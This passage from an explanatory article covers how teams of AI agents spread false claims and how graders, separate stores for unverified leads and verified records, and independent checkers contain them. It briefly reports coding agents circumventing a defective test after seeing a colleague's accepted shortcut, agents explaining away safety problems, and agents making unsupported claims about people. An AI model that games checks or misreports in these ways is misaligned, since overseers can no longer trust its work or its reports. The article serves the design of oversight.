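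Clearing the conversation removes the arguments that kept the agent on one idea, but it wouldn't remove a false claim from the files, so every copy would start with the same mistake. The method also needs a score to pick the best copy, and agents discussing a rumour about a plant closure have no such score.

### Who reads whom

Restricting which agents read each other's output keeps some of them unaware of a claim, so they can assess it independently later. The manufacturer could set up a checker that never reads agent B's briefings. If the checker receives the question "Is this supplier closing a plant?" and a list of sources, B's wording will not influence its answer.

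Human groups also produce less varied ideas when everyone can see everyone else's. In an experiment at Binghamton University, people wrote slogans and stories in groups where they could see either the whole group's ideas or only those of their neighbours in a ring. Hiroki Sayama, one of the researchers, said that connecting everybody "killed idea diversity". It also made the participants happier, so a group's satisfaction with a discussion is a poor guide to its value.

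Isolated agents can't build on one another's discoveries. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a shared folder and no fixed roles. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. In another test, four communicating agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits. The best of four independent agents needed 3,160 bytes.

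However, Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing is limited or when nothing clearly measures progress. With a clear measure, agents can check a claim before they get carried away by it. If one agent claims to have greatly compressed a program, the others can run the program and count the bytes.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) found a similar pattern. Teams improved most over their best member on benchmarks where agents could recognise correct reasoning once one of them produced it. The correlation was 0.90, though across only eight benchmarks. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, teams averaged 66.7%. Picking a correct answer whenever any member had one would have given 59.0%, so discussion produced some solutions that no agent had found alone.

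These results suggest that agents should share freely when they can test what they receive, and work separately for longer when they can't. They don't settle whether the team should have a central agent. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *Language model teams as distributed systems* that centralised and decentralised teams are vulnerable in different ways, as the theory of computer networks predicts. In the planted-error experiments, for example, star networks contained most errors that began with a worker but spread every error that began with the central agent.

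### A thousand agents and a proof checker

Mathematics has an unusually good way to recognise a correct answer, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is greater than 2.

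One lead agent split up the work and assigned it to 999 helpers. Each agent had its own isolated machine and its own copy of the project, and they all used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove: the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. To add a proof to the project's main version, an agent had to submit it to a grader. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

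Anthropic's first Lean proof of the theorem, published in September 2026, took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a shared tree of statements linked by checked proofs, so agents can find and reuse results instead of proving them again (DAPLab, 2026). The November team didn't use Prove2Me and used a third as many output tokens. But it started with 47 proved results from the first project and a sketch of the proof, so the two projects' times aren't a fair comparison of team structures.

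The grader stops a false claim from gaining standing through repetition. Suppose an agent writes in the database that it has proved milestone 12, and 200 others repeat this in their notes. An agent that needs milestone 12 may believe them and plan its work accordingly. But however many agents believe the claim, Lean won't accept a finished proof that uses the milestone unless the milestone's own proof is there and passes.

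Lean also blocks circular proofs, whereas no similar check stops two news articles from citing each other. Each proof can use only results that Lean has already accepted, so if the proof of milestone 12 relies on milestone 30 and the proof of 30 relies on 12, Lean rejects both.

A grader must close loopholes in Lean's check, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that the September proof contains no such placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In the November run, Anthropic supplied the statements and their definitions, which kept the agents from proving an easier theorem under the same name.

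The grader checked proofs but not the notes in the database. If an agent wrongly noted that an approach was a dead end, other agents could still have repeated the note and avoided the approach. Repeating such errors could waste the team's time, but it couldn't put a false theorem into the finished proof.

A formal proof checker such as Lean can make an elaborate team less necessary. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that only alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

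### Why most claims have no such checker

Somebody has to observe something or ask someone to find out whether a valve supplier will close its plant, because axioms can't settle it, and the result is usually evidence rather than proof. Suppose a reader gives the rumour of a closure an 80% chance of being true, then phones the supplier, which denies it. If suppliers deny such rumours 90% of the time when they are false and 30% of the time when they are true, the denial divides the odds by three. The probability falls from 80% to 57%, which leaves the manufacturer still uncertain.

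*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A team can check thousands of proofs in a day, but it may have to choose one or two hypotheses to test in a laboratory. Until a hypothesis is tested, agents can keep citing it as though it were settled.

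### Two kinds of shared memory

The Fermat team in effect had two shared memories, a database that any agent could write to and a main version that proofs could enter only through the grader. A company can do the same for ordinary facts by keeping unverified leads in one store and verified records in another. Agents can read both stores but write only to the first. Only a person or a separate checking program can move a claim to the second.

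In the manufacturer's case, agent C would have filed the rumour as a lead. A week later, agent A would have found nothing about it in the verified records and could have told the manager that the company had one unverified lead. Keeping leads in a separate store is safer than labelling them in a single database, where an agent might drop the warning label while rewriting an entry. With separate stores, an agent that rewrites a lead still can't move it into the verified records.

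The boundary between leads and verified facts needs two rules. First, a claim should cross it only when somebody adds evidence from outside the team. Otherwise, five agents could promote a rumour by agreeing on it. Second, a conclusion that depends on a lead must remain a lead. If C infers a valve shortage from the rumour and files the shortage as a verified fact, the rumour has crossed the boundary in another form. Xie and colleagues similarly placed a filter between agents that compared each new claim with a stock of confirmed ones.

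A trusted store can also spread one mistake to everyone. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which coding agents worked with a defective automated test and were told not to circumvent it. Nearly all cheated when their shared record contained a colleague's accepted shortcut, while very few did when it contained only legitimate work. This account is second-hand, and the experiments tested how agents behaved, not whether they repeated false claims. But a false claim that has passed a faulty check might well spread in the same way, because other agents would see it marked "accepted" and think they needn't check it again.

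Most claims will probably never leave the unverified store, because checking them all would take too much work. A claim is worth checking when an expensive or irreversible action depends on it. For example, the manufacturer should investigate this rumour about its supplier before buying six months' stock of valves.

### Checking a claim at its origin

A checker that reads only B's briefing can judge whether the sentence about the plant is clear and consistent with the rest, but it can't see that the forum post said "might". It has to follow the provenance record back to the post, compare the wording, and ask whether the author was in a position to know. For this rumour, this takes little work and settles more than a long discussion among agents that have read only the briefing.

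Checking at the origin works especially well when agents can repeat the original work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week experiment in which research agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The setting was favourable because most studies concerned small language models that another agent could easily retest.

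Reviewing only the written paper is a weaker check than reviewing it with its underlying files. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used one automatic reviewer that read only the AI-written papers and other reviewers that also had the files. It concludes that the paper-only reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation".

To find software flaws, Anthropic had 45 agents examine 15 open-source projects, share a forum and review one another's findings. An arbiter agent outside the team then decided whether each reported flaw was both real and new. It helps to judge these separately, because a report can describe a real flaw that is already listed or a new one that doesn't exist.

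The experiment doesn't show how much the reviews or the arbiter helped. The team found 266 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 21 for independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens. Anthropic also told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, and about half of the team's flaws were elsewhere. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

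Peer review can fail because no agent takes responsibility for the whole system. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents building software or writing consulting proposals often behaved less safely than a single agent. Having the agents criticise each other's work or coordinate in a group chat didn't reliably help. Agents in teams were less likely to look for problems in the overall system, and more likely to explain away the ones they found. Making one agent responsible for safety did work, as did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. The study was about safety rather than echo loops, but the same remedies would suit a claim that every agent assumes another has checked.

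### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false claims get past both, but if they miss exactly the same claims, 20% still get through, as they would with one checker.

Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes and to agree with what they hear. A checker should therefore run on a different model where possible, and should not see other checkers' verdicts before giving its own. Giving the checker a new kind of evidence helps even more. If it runs the program or phones the supplier, the outcome doesn't depend on the model's opinion, although the model may still choose a poor test or misread the result.

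### The same fix in different teams

A measure that helps one team can be useless to another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several people with teams in which each person had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings, and each setting needed a different remedy. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| What the agents shared | What helped | Effect |
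|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | A lead that directed the others | Better results at every team size |
| A queue for software changes | A lead, a stated order of priority and an early decision on what to drop | From 81% to 97% of the best possible value |
| A clinic's calendar | Explicit instructions on booking urgent patients | From 70.5% to 95.3% of patients handled successfully |
| A group order or booking | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages | Rescued 73.1% of failed runs, compared with 45.5% for simply trying again |

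Letting only the lead place the group order made little difference. With this rule, 47.4% of the failed runs succeeded on a second attempt, about the same as without any change. The lead could still act before reading what the others had sent. Across four models, someone had sent the key request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had the request in its context when it acted in only 47% to 67% of cases.

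A correction to a false claim could go unread in the same way. If A sends C a retraction of the rumour while C is updating the supplier database, C may save the rumour anyway. Software could prevent this by making C read all waiting messages before it saves anything.

Cutting off messages also had opposite effects in the two settings. In the computing-budget setting, Opus 5 teams achieved 7% of the best possible value without a message channel and 30% with one. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, at 81.0% compared with 69.5%, though the agents could still share information through patient notes.

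In more than half of the group-order runs with Claude teams, an agent also made a claim about a person that had no basis in the information available to it. Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, including those from its own teams, and nobody compared its judgements with human ones. Paliskara and colleagues did not measure circular reporting, so their results are better evidence that a remedy's effect depends on the setting than that any particular remedy will stop a rumour.

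Tests in which agents shared a goal gave similar results. Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 percentage points higher, but which one was better depended on the task. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, the games were consistently bad, and neither fixed roles nor an agent acting as chief executive made much difference.

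Even a team that works well may not justify its cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building web applications, using two models at two levels of effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much and scored significantly better in only one of the four comparisons. For many jobs, one agent with a good checker will be cheaper. It can't pick up false agreement from other agents, though it can still be misled by rereading its own old notes.
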